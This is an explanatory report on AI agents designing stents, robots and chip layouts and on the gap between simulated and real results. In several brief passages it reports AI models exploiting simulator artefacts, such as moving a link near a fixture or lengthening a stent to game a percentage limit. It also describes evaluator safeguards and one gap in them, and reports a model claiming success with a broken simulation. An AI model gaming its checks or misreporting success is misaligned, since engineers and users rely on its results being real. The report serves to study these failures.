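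GPT-6 Astra redesigned this stent by setting about 1,650 CAD values, with a budget of 15 simulations of about two hours each. Most of its designs can be written down with only 27 to 40 values, because the agent gave whole families of bends the same shape. The aim was to lower the 90th percentile of the strains in the 60 bends without making the expanded stent narrower, letting it shorten more, or using more metal. The agent reduced that percentile by 32%, while Tosca reduced it by 10% from the same starting design with the same budget.

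The two-hour model leaves out crimping and damage to the metal. A colleague of the researchers ran one of the agent's earlier designs through a fuller model that includes both and takes 17 to 39 hours per stent. This design had 25% less strain than the original in the two-hour model, but only 14% less in the fuller one. The added physics may not explain the whole difference, because the fuller model also used a different magnesium alloy.

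At the stent's most damaged spot, the redesign had 63% less damage than the original, but damage passed a critical level in 8.6% of its metal, compared with 7.0% in the original. It also needed about 16% more force to crimp, and neighbouring bends touched when it was fully crimped. Nothing in the simple model depends on crimping, so a search that uses it could avoid the crimping problems only by luck. The paper reports no such check for the design with the 32% reduction.

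### How a search finds a simulator's errors

Every simulator is wrong for some designs. An engineer who simulates three designs will probably not encounter the worst errors, but a search through hundreds may well do so, because it keeps the highest-scoring designs, including any whose scores are inflated by simulator errors.

Suppose one design in 200 triggers a flaw in the simulator that gives it a better score than any sound design could get. If the designs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* designs triggers the flaw is 1 − 0.995^*n*. This is 5% for 10 designs, 39% for 100, and 92% for 500. Whenever it happens, the top-scoring design is one that triggered the flaw.

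Smaller errors also distort the result. Suppose the real gains of the designs vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the simulator adds an independent error of the same size. With normal distributions, half of the winner's simulated gain is error on average:

| Designs tried | Simulated gain of the winner | Its real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 5.4 |
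| 100 | 17.7 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 22.9 | 11.5 |

A longer search finds better designs, though it also overstates their performance more. But if the simulation has a serious flaw, a longer search can make the final design worse.

Starostina and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind. They rebuilt four designs with slightly thinner struts and a new mesh, which should have lowered the strain score by about 0.0002. Instead, all four scores rose, by 0.0008 to 0.0031. The researchers had expected a rise because the originals were the best designs of their runs, and had probably scored well partly because the mesh happened to lower their scores. This effect is far too small to explain the agent's improvement from 0.1604 to 0.1085.

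Real searches don't try designs at random. A search that follows earlier scores can reach a simulator's errors sooner than the random example suggests, because it makes more designs like the ones that scored well. Chi and colleagues found that one run of 256 attempts by a model did about 10% better than the best of 16 separate runs of 16 attempts. Random guesses would show no difference, so the model probably used its earlier results. When they ran the model for 500 attempts on each task, new best scores became rarer in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of the attempt, and there were typically seven per task. This pattern alone doesn't show that the model was learning, because independent random guesses would also produce it, with six or seven new bests.

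A search can easily leave a simulator's *validation domain*, the range of conditions in which somebody has checked the simulator against measurements, and the simulator will still return a number. This happened in Tosca's run on the stent. The researchers had data on how the metal behaves up to a plastic strain of 0.177, and beyond that their model keeps the stress constant however far the metal stretches. Tosca was minimising the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, and eventually lowered it by 39%. Meanwhile, the strain in neighbouring areas that it couldn't move reached 0.47, far beyond the data. The separate strain score that the researchers used to judge all designs was best at Tosca's third simulation and then got worse.

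Language models can find such shortcuts too. In one trial, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the stent's numbers without saying what the object was. The simulation holds the stent at three points, which artificially strains the nearby bends. The model moved a connecting link away from one of these bends. This didn't lower the strain score, and it made the stent shorten 66% more. When told the part was a stent, the model made it longer in two of three answers. A longer stent shortens less as a percentage even if it loses as many millimetres, so the researchers set the limit on shortening in millimetres.

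### Safeguards and missing physics

Chi and colleagues use several safeguards against false scores. The agent can't edit the evaluator or the reference data, and its design runs in a separate temporary folder. Scores come from the evaluator's own output, not from a file that the design could write. These safeguards prevent most direct tampering, but not all of it. In a task to design a light steel tower, for example, one check relies on the number of evaluations that the design itself reports.

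Many evaluators also test a design under several conditions, for example by changing the random seed, a number that determines the random events in a simulation. A robot controller then can't succeed merely because it suits one gust of wind. This helps less if the agent is tested under the same conditions at every attempt. In one data centre control task, the agent can read all four scenarios in advance, each covering eight days of weather and electricity supply. After 100 attempts, its controller may be closely adapted to those 32 days. Evaluators could detect this by scoring the final design on scenarios the agent has never seen.

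A third safeguard is to solve the problem again independently. For trusses, the evaluator calculates the weight and stresses itself and ignores any figures the agent supplies. Repeating the calculation with a finer mesh or a different program can also reveal numerical errors, such as the understated stress at the step in Tosca's plate.

None of these safeguards detects physics that is missing from the simulation. Two independent programs that both leave out crimping will agree on the strain in a stent, even if no machine can crimp it. Locking the evaluator doesn't help if it was wrong from the start. Starostina and colleagues tested this risk by asking AI models to set up their own simulation of a simple metal bar. In three of nine sessions, the weakest model, Qwen 3.5, reported success with a simulation that ran but measured the wrong thing. In one, for example, the pulling force was zero.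 For the stent, people wrote and checked the set-up.

Missing physics is especially dangerous for an optimised design because the search tends to use up the safety margins. The agent's best stent is only 0.003 mm wider inside than the minimum, and the simple model doesn't include manufacturing tolerances. In the charging task, a two-degree error may not matter for a slow profile that stays far below the temperature limit, but the fastest permitted profile probably runs up to the limit, so the same error would make the real cell too hot. Evaluators can compensate by tightening each limit by the simulator's known error. With a 45°C limit and an error of up to two degrees, they would reject any design that exceeds 43°C in the simulation.

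To do that, they have to know how large the error is, and comparing one simulator with another gives only a partial answer. The charging model describes a single cell with fixed properties, so it can't show how much cells from the same factory differ, or how much hotter a cell gets when neighbouring cells in a battery pack are charging too. Engineers estimate such errors by comparing simulations with measurements, as part of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. The measurements should include designs like those the search produces, because a simulator that is accurate for ordinary charging profiles may be wrong about an unusually fast one.

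## Physical tests of designs that passed in simulation

Measuring how wrong a simulator is about the designs a search produces requires building those designs. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a design behaves in a simulator and how it behaves when built. Li and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure whether designs that pass in simulation also pass physical tests. Nehme, Nam and colleagues at MIT did so in *RoboBuilder* (2026). They had AI agents design small robots in a simulator, then built the ones that passed and ran them on a real obstacle course.

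### The robots and the course

Each agent received a description of an obstacle and a stock of 3,057 construction-toy parts of 132 types, including beams, gears, wheels, chains, motors and battery boxes. It submitted a list of parts with their positions and connections, and a motor program (a timed list of speeds). The program couldn't use sensors, so a robot couldn't correct itself if it started to slip or drift.

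The ten obstacles are a ramp, a wall, steps, a gap, a gap with a drop, a narrow bridge, a rope, round bumps, a seesaw and a U-turn on a tilted plate. Each has three levels, with the obstacle getting harder and the time limit tighter. The four agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent had 30 simulations for each obstacle and level. An agent with no passing design after those got another 30, and could then add up to four copies of one 3D-printed part it had invented.

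To pass in simulation, a robot had to reach the goal in time and stay upright there for five seconds. It had to do this from the normal start, from a start 1 mm to one side, and with its commands delayed by 50 milliseconds. The agents passed 86 of their 120 tasks. Two conventional search programs given the same parts and the same 30 simulations passed none.

Nehme and colleagues hand-assembled the designs that passed in simulation. They ran each robot up to three times without changing its program and counted it as crossing if it succeeded once. They built 135 robots in total, including those used to calibrate the simulator and later redesigns, and estimate that this took 240 hours.

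### What the gap measures

The researchers define the gap as a conditional probability. Let *V* be 1 if a design passes in simulation and *Y* be 1 if it works when built. Then

gap = Pr(*Y* = 0 | *V* = 1)

which is the share of simulated passes that fail for real. In the invented table of 900 building designs, the gap is 21%, although the false-pass rate is 50%. An evaluator can measure the gap by building only accepted designs. To measure the false-pass rate, somebody also has to build designs that the simulator rejected.

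The gap depends on the designs as well as the simulator. Suppose 95% of sound designs and 20% of unsound ones pass in simulation. If half the simulated designs are sound, 17% of those that pass will fail physical tests. If only one in ten is sound, 65% will fail with the same simulator. A gap measured on easy tasks, or with a strong AI system, is therefore a poor predictor of the gap on hard tasks or with a weaker system.

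### From no successes to two in three

The first version of the simulator used published data about the parts, and estimates where no data existed. Of 22 robots that agents designed at this stage, 15 passed in simulation. None of those 15 crossed the real course in a total of 44 tries. By the exact form of the 3/*n* calculation, this result is still compatible with a real success rate of up to 18% for designs that pass in this version of the simulator.

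The researchers then asked Opus 5.5 to correct the simulator. It requested simple bench measurements, such as the angle at which a car starts to slide on a tilted course board, and compared videos of the real runs with simulations of the same moments. It adjusted the simulator's parameters and added missing physical effects. A change stayed only if the simulator then reproduced the training videos and was accurate on a separate set of validation videos.

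With the corrected simulator, the agents designed new robots for the benchmark:

| | Passed in simulation | Crossed for real | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First simulator | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Corrected simulator, level 1 | 39 | 30 | 77% |
| Corrected simulator, level 2 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Corrected simulator, level 3 | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| Corrected simulator, all levels | 86 | 57 | 66% |

The first row comes from different designs, so the table is not a clean before-and-after comparison. The corrected simulator gets 20 of 22 outcomes right on the original designs, but Opus 5.5 had fitted it to videos of those robots. It also gets nine of the ten validation runs right, though these runs were used to help decide which changes to keep. The 66% is the most trustworthy figure because it comes from robots that were not used in the fitting. These robots are also the kind of designs an evaluator cares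 about, since an agent had searched for them in this simulator.

The level 3 figure is very uncertain. With 19 robots, the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 64%. Fewer of the designs are probably sound on harder obstacles, which alone would widen the gap, so the decline from level to level doesn't prove that the simulator is less accurate there.

Counting a robot as a success if it crossed even once in three tries made little difference to the results. At levels 1 and 2, 68% of individual tries succeeded, and 73% of robots crossed at least once. If every try had an independent 68% chance of success, 97% of robots would have crossed at least once. Most robots must therefore have crossed nearly every time or not at all. Running the same robot again reveals little, because the fault usually lies in the design or the assembly. The researchers built each design only once, so they can't separate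 these two causes.

The simulator ranked the robots that worked fairly well. Among 48 designs that crossed both in simulation and in reality, the rank correlation between simulated and real crossing times was 0.78, where 1 would mean an identical order.

### What the first simulator got wrong

The largest measured error concerned the friction pin, a small peg that joins two beams and resists turning. The first simulator assumed a pin could hold a torque of 24.5 newton-millimetres. When the researchers hung beams from a pinned joint, the joint held about 4.5. A joint with the assumed strength could hold up a ten-gram part 25 cm away, but a real joint can hold it less than 5 cm away. An agent that relied on the simulator would have had no reason to brace a long arm, and long frames did sag on the course.

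Tyres also gripped the boards less than the simulator assumed. Other effects were missing altogether, because the simulator treated the joints between parts as unbreakable and the gears as perfectly meshed. These are some of the failures that led Opus 5.5 to add physics:

| What happened on the course | What the simulator then gained |
|---|---|
| The battery box came off on a steep ramp | Joints that let go when overloaded |
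| The battery stack peeled off on the steps | Joints that peel apart gradually |
| The motor whined but the wheels didn't turn | Loosely built gears that slip |
| Cars teetered on their free middle wheels over the gap | Axles that rub under load |

*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) lists friction, air resistance, changes in light, noise and sensor delays among the seemingly minor things that simulators tend to ignore. These are hard to deal with in design work because each new design depends on a different set of them. A simulator of one existing robot can model friction for just that robot's tyres, but the simulator in RoboBuilder has to be accurate for any machine that an agent might assemble from the parts, including mechanisms that nobody has thought of yet.

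The corrected simulator still passed 29 robots that failed on the physical course. At levels 1 and 2, most of these stalled at a step, an edge or a wall, fell off, tipped over or got stuck hanging under the rope. The researchers attribute these failures to flexing frames, bad timing, parts that worked loose, drivetrains built too tight, and robots built slightly asymmetrical. Better physics wouldn't fix the last two problems, because the simulator models the robot as drawn rather than as built.

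That gives simple designs an advantage that the simulator does not reward. The median passing robot had 114 pieces, 2.6 times as many as the passing robot with the fewest pieces for the same task. In a randomly chosen pair of one robot that crossed and one that failed, the one that crossed has fewer pieces about two-thirds of the time. Part of this difference is because harder obstacles require bigger robots, so it doesn't prove that removing pieces would help.

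### Redesign after a real failure

Engineers expect a first prototype to fail, and they learn from the failure. To test whether agents could do the same, Nehme and colleagues returned every failure at levels 1 and 2 to the agent that had designed the robot.

The agent first compared the videos with its simulation and recorded when they diverged, which part was involved, and whether the cause was the design, the simulator or the assembly. It could then correct its own copy of the simulator, changing at most two parameters, adding at most one, and writing at most 150 lines of code. An automatic check accepted the correction only if the old design now failed in simulation as it had in the video. Finally, the agent designed a new robot, which had to pass the usual test and at least three of five simulations that randomly varied motor strength, the starting position of the wheels or legs, and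 any parameters the agent was unsure about.

For example, Opus 5.5 designed a robot with spoked wheels for the level 2 bumps. It crossed them in simulation, but on the physical course its wheels spun against a ridge. The agent lowered the simulated friction between hard plastic and the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30, and the simulated robot then got stuck too. The agent's new design, which had more leg-like wheels driven through a worm gear, crossed the real bumps.

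One round of this cut failures from 18 to 5. Among tasks passed in simulation, the share that also had a working real robot rose from 73% to 93%, and it reached 100% for Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The 93% counts successes on either the first or second attempt, so it does not measure the reliability of the improved simulations. Agents produced 18 redesigns that passed in simulation, including one for a robot outside the main count, and 14 of them (78%) crossed. That is not much better than the 73% for the first designs. Most of the rise to 93% came from giving failed designs a second attempt. If 73% succeed at first and about 72% of the rest succeed on the second attempt, the total is 93%. The redesigns faced obstacles that an earlier robot had failed to cross, so the 78% may understate the improvement.

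It's also unclear what helped, because there was no comparison group of agents that redesigned without seeing a video, and nobody rebuilt the failed designs to see whether more careful assembly would have been enough. The researchers say they can't isolate the contribution of the simulator corrections. Each correction fits a single failure, and no one checked it against the other filmed runs. The new robots also ran on the same course as the old ones, so the result shows that agents can recover from a failure they have seen, but not that their next design for a different obstacle would be any better.

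The 93% figure is more relevant for a firm that can build another prototype after one breaks, and the 73% figure for a firm that gets only one attempt, as with most buildings.

### One robot for all ten obstacles

Every agent passed at least nine of the ten level 1 obstacles in simulation when it could design a separate robot for each. The researchers then asked for a single robot that could cross all ten, with a different motor program for each. The agents had 300 simulations and had to 3D-print the robot's structure. These are the numbers of obstacles passed:

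| Agent | Separate robots, simulated | Single robot, simulated | Single robot, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 5 | 6 |

A robot needs ground clearance for the bumps, a narrow track for the bridge, a long reach for the wall, and a light chassis that hangs from above for the rope, and these requirements conflict. Someone who had seen only the first column might have concluded that level 1 was solved. The comparison is imperfect because the single robots had printed frames instead of standard beams, but the drop is far too large for that to be the likely explanation.

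Dividing up the work helped a little. In one variant, ten specialist agents each worked on one obstacle and another agent combined their designs. In the best versions, the three stronger agents' combined designs crossed seven obstacles, though only in simulation. With GPT-6 Astra, the specialists' separate robots crossed nine, so combining them lost two. Each variant ran only once, and an early version of the method reduced Opus 5.5's result from five obstacles to two.

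Real engineering is more like the single robot than the separate ones, because one design has to meet several requirements at once. For example, the cable trays in an office building have to carry the current, fit above the ceiling and stay clear of the ventilation ducts.

### Designs that the simulator rejected

Nehme and colleagues didn't build robots that failed in simulation because they expected most of them to fail physically too. This was a sensible use of 240 hours, but it left false fails, where the simulator rejects a robot that would have worked, almost unmeasured. At level 3, for example, 19 of the agents' 40 designs passed in simulation, and eight of those crossed when built. If the simulator also rejected some robots that would have crossed, the agents are better than those eight proven successes suggest.

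The single robots ran on all ten courses whatever the simulator had predicted, so they offer a little evidence about whether it rejects designs that would work. Opus 5.5's robot crossed the bumps after failing them in the official simulation, and GPT-6.1 Sol's did the same on the gap with a drop. Both designs were borderline in simulation. Opus 5.5's robot passed the bumps in seven of ten simulations with slightly varied conditions, and GPT-6.1 Sol's failed the gap only when its commands came 50 milliseconds late. A strict simulated test is bound to reject some borderline designs that would work.

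The four robots crossed 19 of 40 obstacles in simulation and 19 of 40 on the physical course. But two robots did worse on the course than in simulation and two did better, so the simulator must have been wrong about at least four of the 40 results. A simulator can therefore be right about a system's overall success rate and still be wrong about particular designs. Anyone deciding whether to build a particular design needs accurate predictions for that design.

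### Robot programs written by agents

In other studies the robot already exists and the AI system only writes its program. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReSkill*, tested this with Opus 5.5 and a two-armed robot. For each of eight tasks, a person guided the robot through the job once by remote control, and an AI-assisted process rebuilt the scene in a simulator. The agent developed its program there. The researchers then froze the program and ran it ten times in the rebuilt scene and ten times on the robot:

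| Task | Simulated successes | Real successes |
|---|---|---|
| Apple into bowl | 10 | 9 |
| Cup into box | 10 | 9 |
| Spoon onto plate | 10 | 8 |
| One cup into another | 10 | 8 |
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 9 |
| Block into bowl | 10 | 9 |
| Sorting a block with both arms | 7 | 6 |
| Sweeping a block into a dustpan | 5 | 4 |
| Total (out of 80) | 72 | 62 |

The success rate fell from 90% in simulation to 77.5% on the robot. Every task lost one or two successes, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. If the trials are independent, the 95% interval for the drop is roughly 1 to 24 percentage points. On the six tasks where the program succeeded in all ten simulated trials, it failed in 8 of 60 real trials. The tasks that were hardest in simulation were also the hardest on the robot.

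The causes differ from those in RoboBuilder because this robot has cameras. Sun and colleagues trace six of the 18 real failures to perception, where reflections or obstructions caused the program to miss or misidentify an object. Eight occurred during contact, mostly when the brush lost the block or the block slipped as one arm passed it to the other. In the remaining four, the program misjudged when a step was finished and moved on too early or too late.

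The last kind of mistake can go unnoticed for a long time in simulation. In a separate simulated task, where a robot puts tools away, 24 of the 26 failures late in development had passed the program's own checks. The simulator detected them because it tracks every object's exact position, but with a real robot, a person has to look at where the objects ended up.

Camera input can account for a large part of the gap between simulated and real performance, even when a task involves almost no mechanics. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, trained an agent to play video games in simulation, then had it watch a real screen through a camera and press keys on an emulated keyboard. It did far worse than a human player, while an agent trained directly on this equipment reached about half the human level.

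*Agentic RSR* (2026), by Li, Feng and colleagues, covers 18 tasks on two robots, with scenes that an agent reconstructed from video. GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs and completed ten of the tasks in simulation, eight of which also succeeded on the robot. This does not establish that the method transfers about as well as ReSkill's. With only ten tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 94%, and GPT-6 Astra kept control during the real runs. It could check the scene again after a failure, retry or change its approach, whereas the ReSkill programs had to work without changes. An agent that can recover from failures will hide some of the simulator's errors. That is acceptable if the agent will also control the robot in actual use, but the result measures the agent and the simulator together.

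Across all 18 tasks, the team counted eight successes on the robot, and all eight had passed in simulation. If the team gave the eight tasks that failed in simulation a fair trial on the robot, this is modest evidence that the simulator produced few false fails.

Both sets of programs lost less performance between simulation and reality than the RoboBuilder designs did. One likely reason is that the programs ran on finished hardware whose manufacturer had already dealt with sagging frames and slipping gears. When an AI system also designs the hardware, the simulator has to model far more details correctly. Results from programming existing robots therefore probably overstate how well simulation predicts the real performance of structural or mechanical designs.

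### Other machines, and who does the measuring

People were building computer-designed machines long before language models. Nehme and colleagues mention robots from 2000 made of evolved trusses and actuators, and later robots assembled from living cells or printed with legs. In all of these, people defined the range of possible designs in advance, for example as a grid of cells or a body with adjustable dimensions. Nehme and colleagues also cite a team that built three continuum robots designed by a language model. Continuum robots bend along their whole length, like an elephant's trunk. That team found a sim-to-real gap too, but three robots are too few to estimate how often such designs work.

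It matters who carries out the tests. The RoboBuilder researchers work at a university and tested models from two companies on a course they had built themselves. They judged from videos whether a robot had crossed, and are releasing 461 of the recordings so outsiders can check their decisions. Sun and colleagues tested their own methods, as did Li, Feng and colleagues. Their numbers could still be right, and both groups report many failures, but nobody has yet repeated the tests independently.

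A company's announcement that its AI system has designed a working circuit board, chip or rocket engine deserves more caution, because even a sound measurement shows only one success. To judge how reliable the system is, a reader needs to know how many designs the company built before this one, what its engineers changed by hand, and whether anyone outside the company measured the result. Firing a rocket engine for a few seconds is also a much easier test than firing it for several minutes on every flight.

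Companies and researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures, which can make a mediocre method look excellent. Suppose 20 companies each build one AI-designed engine, and each engine has a 15% chance of working. On average three will work, and there is a 96% chance that at least one will. If only the successful companies issue a press release, the public will typically hear of three engines, all of which worked.

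## Chip layout: a surrogate score checked against the finished layout

A single attempt to manufacture a chip can cost tens of millions of dollars (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026, *Design Conductor*), and the chips arrive months later. Engineers therefore use software to choose between layouts. For a large circuit, evaluating one layout in software can take hours or days, which is too slow for a search through many thousands. Such a search usually relies on a *surrogate score*, a quickly computed number that stands in for the quality measure that matters. Anyone with the right software can finish the layout afterwards and check whether the score predicted its quality well.

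### From seconds to months

A digital chip has two main kinds of components. *Standard cells* are logic gates and other tiny circuits, and a chip can have millions of them. *Macros* are much larger blocks, mostly memories, and a large circuit may have a few hundred. *Macro placement* means deciding where the macros go. Software then fits the standard cells into the remaining space, distributes the clock signal and routes the wires. A badly placed memory can force thousands of wires to take longer routes.

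Engineers judge the finished layout by its power consumption, area and performance. Performance depends on timing, because a signal has to arrive before the clock's next tick. If some arrive late, the chip has to run more slowly.

| Measure | Time per layout | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate score | seconds | timing, power, the actual wires |
| Full placement and routing | hours or days | errors in the software's model of the factory process |
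| Manufactured chip | months | conditions nobody has tested |

A search can't use the second measure throughout because it has to evaluate too many layouts. Google's placement method, for example, tries 256 layouts per round of training in its current default settings. A run of 400 rounds therefore needs about 100,000 layouts, which would take a single machine 58 years if finishing each one took five hours.

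### Google's score and what it leaves out

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described this method in *Nature* in 2021, released a version of the code as Circuit Training in 2022, and renamed it AlphaChip in 2024. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. The program puts the macros on a grid one at a time. A second program spreads clusters of standard cells around them, and the layout then gets a cost, where lower is better:

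cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

To estimate the wirelength, the program draws the smallest rectangle around the points that a wire has to connect and takes half the perimeter. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the rectangle is 3 by 4, so the estimate is 7. The program adds up these estimates and scales the total. Density measures how tightly the components are packed, and congestion measures how much wiring has to fit in the available space.

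The formula doesn't include timing or power. Shorter wires generally help with both, but the sum treats all wires alike, while timing depends on a few critical ones. Suppose the clock ticks every nanosecond and a signal takes 0.2 ns to travel each millimetre of wire. A circuit has five connections, and logic gates add 0.2 ns of delay to each of the first four and 0.6 ns to the fifth. Layout A uses 1 mm of wire for each of the first four and 3 mm for the fifth, for a total of 7 mm. Layout B uses 2 mm for each of the first four and 1 mm for the fifth, for a total of 9 mm. If density and congestion are the same, A has the better score. But its fifth signal takes 1.2 ns and arrives late, while every signal in B arrives within 0.8 ns.

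The same thing happens in real circuits. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested Google's method with commercial layout software, and a journal accepted their expanded study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025. They compared it with three other programs and with layouts by human experts. One of the programs uses simulated annealing, a decades-old search method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. These are their results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros, in a 45-nanometre technology:

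| Layout by | Surrogate cost | Routed wire | Slowest signal late by | Total lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 230 ps | 3,013 ns |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 230 ps | 1,487 ns |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 144 ps | 356 ns |
| AlphaChip, not pre-trained | 1.057 | 47.8 m | 205 ps | 1,203 ns |
| RePlAce (academic placer) | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 191 ps | 868 ns |
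| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 97 ps | 322 ns |

On the surrogate score, where lower is better, the annealing layout gets 0.054 + 0.5 × 0.711 + 0.5 × 0.936 = 0.878 and the human layout gets 0.054 + 0.5 × 1.158 + 0.5 × 1.260 = 1.263. Their wirelength terms are equal, so the difference comes entirely from density and congestion. Yet the finished human layout has 10% less wire than the finished annealing layout, uses slightly less power and could run about 10% faster. This may be because experts often pack macros along the edges of the chip, which raises the density term but leaves the middle free for standard cells.

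### How well the surrogate predicts the result

The surrogate score and total lateness put only two of the table's 15 pairs of layouts in the same order. BlackParrot is an extreme case, though. For a larger circuit in the same technology, the two measures agree on seven of 15 pairs, about as many as expected by chance.

Cheng and colleagues also measured the relationship within a single method. They had AlphaChip, without pre-training, produce 30 layouts of a processor called Ariane, all with a surrogate cost below 1.0, and finished each one. They report the Kendall rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column converts it back into the share in the same order, assuming no ties:

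| Final measure | Kendall correlation with the surrogate | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.402 | 70% |
| Power | 0.320 | 66% |
| Total lateness | 0.090 | 55% |
| Area | 0.058 | 53% |
| Lateness of the slowest signal | 0.051 | 53% |

With 30 layouts, two unrelated measures would have a correlation between about −0.25 and 0.25 in 95% of cases. The surrogate therefore predicts wirelength and power to some extent, but there is no sign that it predicts timing or area.

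These correlations would probably be higher if the sample included bad layouts, because a surrogate can more easily tell a bad layout from a decent one than rank several decent ones. But a search ends by choosing among decent layouts, so the low correlations are the relevant ones for that choice.

Timing is also hard to predict because it varies so much by chance. In nine further runs on Ariane, the surrogate cost stayed between 0.934 and 0.965, while total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 ns. Even an excellent surrogate might not predict all of that variation.

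A second team, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), found similar problems with a simpler surrogate, macro wirelength, which is the estimated length of the wires between macros only. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* describes their benchmark, ChiPBench, in which they ran six placement methods, not including AlphaChip, on 20 circuits and finished the layouts with OpenROAD, a free layout program. WireMask-EA, an evolutionary search, reduced macro wirelength by 35% on average compared with OpenROAD's own placer, but its finished layouts had 10% more wire. MaskPlace, a reinforcement-learning method, had 68% more macro wirelength than OpenROAD but slightly less total lateness.

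Wang and colleagues describe macro wirelength as only weakly correlated with final wirelength, timing, power and area. They report Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line rather than whether they rank layouts alike. Their averages can also be used to compare ranks. Of the 21 pairs formed by the six methods and OpenROAD, macro wirelength gives the same order as final wirelength in 11, and the same order as total lateness in only six.

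For one circuit, a version of Ariane, the surrogate predicted wirelength very well but timing very badly. Macro wirelength put 20 of 21 pairs in the same order as final wirelength did, but only four in the same order as total lateness. AutoDMP had the least macro wirelength and by far the worst timing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the software adding fewer buffers (small amplifiers that speed up signals on long wires) when it tried to repair the timing.

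A surrogate that takes more computation can help. Once the standard cells are in place, a program can estimate the total wirelength, and Wang and colleagues found that this estimate correlates very strongly with the final wirelength. But final wirelength correlates only weakly with timing, so better wirelength estimates won't solve the timing problem.

Researchers have also tried learning a score from finished expert layouts instead of writing a formula. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026), Chen, Xue and colleagues trained two such scores. One picked out the expert's choice from random alternatives almost every time, yet on Ariane it led to worse wiring and timing than the other, which picked the expert's choice less often. A learned score therefore needs to be checked against finished layouts, just as a formula does.

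### The dispute over AlphaChip

The *Nature* paper made a claim about finished layouts as well as the surrogate score. It claimed that the method took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics", including power, performance and area. It also reported better results than simulated annealing and RePlAce.

Other researchers soon questioned this. A 2022 study from within Google claimed that well-implemented annealing did better, and in 2023 Cheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their own tests. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the 2023 tests hadn't run the method as *Nature* described it. The updated assessment responds to their four main technical objections:

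| Objection to the 2023 tests | Change in the updated tests |
|---|---|
| No pre-training, so the program couldn't learn from earlier chips | Started from a model that Google had pre-trained on 20 blocks of its own chips |
| Too little computing: 20 times fewer processes collecting experience and half as many graphics processors | Raised the number of these processes from 26 to 256, but kept eight graphics processors |
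| Training stopped before it had converged | Doubled the rounds from 200 to 400 and repeated failed runs |
| Old, unrepresentative test circuits (45 and 12 nm) | Added 7 nm circuits, including Google's only public one |

The answer on computing is convincing. Google had used 512 collecting processes and 16 graphics processors, but in a 2022 paper Google engineers recommended a setup with eight graphics processors and reported that more collecting processes speed up training without improving the result. Cheng and colleagues also checked their setup on Google's public circuit and reached a surrogate cost of 0.761, better than Google's published 0.787, so they were probably running the method properly.

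Longer training didn't make the method stable. Two runs with the same settings on the same machine could end differently, one with a good layout and one with none. The researchers tried at least three times before recording a failure.

Pre-training mattered for large circuits. On one with 532 macros, training from scratch failed, while the pre-trained model produced a layout. On the much smaller Ariane, pre-training saved hardly any time, although Google had reported that training from scratch took five times as long. The model was pre-trained on Google's AI chips, which are quite different from the processors used as test circuits. A company that pre-trains on its previous chip and lays out the next version might benefit more, but nobody has tested this publicly.

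Cheng and colleagues only partly answer the objection about chip technology. One of the 7 nm technologies is ASAP7, an academic design kit that isn't tied to any factory. The other is the commercial process behind Google's circuit, but Google's files lack the timing and layout information needed to finish a layout, so Cheng and colleagues could compare only the surrogate cost and estimated wirelength. There is still no public comparison of finished layouts in a commercial technology below 10 nm.

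With these changes, they compared the pre-trained AlphaChip with the alternatives on three circuits in three technologies. Annealing had a lower surrogate cost than AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and less routed wire in seven. AlphaChip had less total lateness in five cases according to their results table, though they report six in the text. The commercial placer had the least wire in eight cases. On the two larger circuits, AlphaChip had a lower surrogate cost than the human experts' layouts in all six cases, but the human layouts were better on the final measures in five.

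For BlackParrot at 45 nm, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, counting each graphics processor as ten ordinary ones. Annealing used about 900, and the commercial placer used fewer than three.

The timing comparisons are less certain than the others because most involve a single layout per method. On Ariane at 7 nm, annealing had a total lateness of 141 ns and AlphaChip 105 ns. Across ten random seeds, however, annealing averaged 94 ns and 141 ns was its worst result, so AlphaChip's apparent win may have been luck.

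Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Cheng and Kahng helped develop RePlAce, one of the programs that Google claimed to have beaten, and the Google researchers were defending their own method. The critics' work is easier to check because their scripts and layouts are public, and others have independently repeated their annealing results. In November 2025, Google's data and code were still not fully available, and Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* claims.

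*Nature* also investigated. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, a commentary that had praised the work was retracted by its author. Google says the journal's investigation ended in April 2024 "entirely in our favor", and the journal removed its editor's note from the paper that September. The chip-design researcher Igor Markov, another critic, responded that none of the major concerns had been addressed. Removing the note shows that the journal let the paper stand, but it provides no new measurements.

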